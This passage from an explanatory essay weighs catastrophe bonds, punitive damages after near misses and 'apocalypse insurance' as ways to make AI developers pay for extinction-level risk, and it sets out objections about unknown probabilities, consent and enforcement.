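A bond could therefore cost a more dangerous developer less. Suppose one company has a 2% chance a year of causing an insurable disaster and almost no chance of causing extinction, while another has a 1% chance a year of each. The second company would pay half as much for its bond, although it is much more dangerous.

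Reti and Weil say their bonds would also make extinction less likely, because developers would improve their safety to pay less. This is plausible for precautions such as better security around a model, which help against both extinction and the catastrophes the bonds cover. The bonds would not encourage a precaution that helps only against extinction unless the safety index gave credit for it, and then the incentive would come from the people who designed the index, not from investors' fear of losing money.

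Courts could make a bond's price reflect some of the risk of losses too large for any bond to cover. Weil would let them award punitive damages after a near miss, large enough to account for the catastrophe that could have followed. If one in 100 near misses would have ended in a disaster that nobody could pay for, each award would include a hundredth of that disaster's cost. A bond that covered these awards would cost more for a developer whose models repeatedly caused near misses. But a hundredth of the cost of extinction is still more than any company or bond could pay, and some US states do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

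### Paying in advance

Some people who fear extinction from AI have proposed a different arrangement, which they call apocalypse insurance. They start from the principle that people who put others at risk should be able to pay for the damage. An insurer would sell a developer cheap cover against destroying the world, because it would never have to pay a claim. They therefore argue that the developer should pay the people it endangers, in advance, for permission to impose the risk. If the developer cannot afford a price those people would accept, it should stop.

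Suppose that a developer creates a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a life is worth $1 million. The developer would owe each person $1,000, or $8 trillion in total. For a one-in-a-million chance, it would owe $1 a person, or $8 billion in total. The sums are meant to be this large, so that a developer could save trillions by making its system safer.

One reply is that nobody knows the probability, and the bill depends entirely on it. Estimates of 0.001% and 10% would produce bills of $80 billion and $800 trillion. A betting market could not reveal the probability, because a person who bets on extinction can never collect. A partial solution is for the pessimist to receive money now and repay more later if the world survives. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction should be willing to take $100 today and repay up to $111, ignoring ordinary interest. But the pessimist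 might spend the money and default, so small probabilities of extinction would be indistinguishable from ordinary credit risk.

Consent is another difficulty. Some people would refuse any sum, and a rich person gains little from another $1,000. If everyone had to agree, one refusal could stop the project, but if a government set the price for everyone, the payment would be more like a tax than a trade. Libertarian critics add that officials could use the same power against any activity whose future harm they could imagine. Defenders answer that factories already pay for pollution even when its exact harm is disputed, and that courts can settle such disputes. This is a fair answer for lead dust, since doctors can measure lead in a child's blood, but no one can similarly measure the harm from a disaster that has never happened.

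A developer might also offer to pay with a share of its future wealth instead of cash. It could promise humanity 91% of the gains from a superhuman AI instead of 90%, declare the debt settled, and continue as before. Requiring cash would prevent this, but it could also block a project that most people would accept because they expect it to cure diseases or make them rich.

Defenders of the idea mostly treat it as a statement of what developers owe, and doubt that any existing institution could collect the money. Some of them would prefer governments to halt the most dangerous work directly. That would remove the need to agree on a price, but governments would still have to judge the danger. A regulator convinced that a new model carried a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would have little reason to charge the developer $8 trillion when it could forbid the training.
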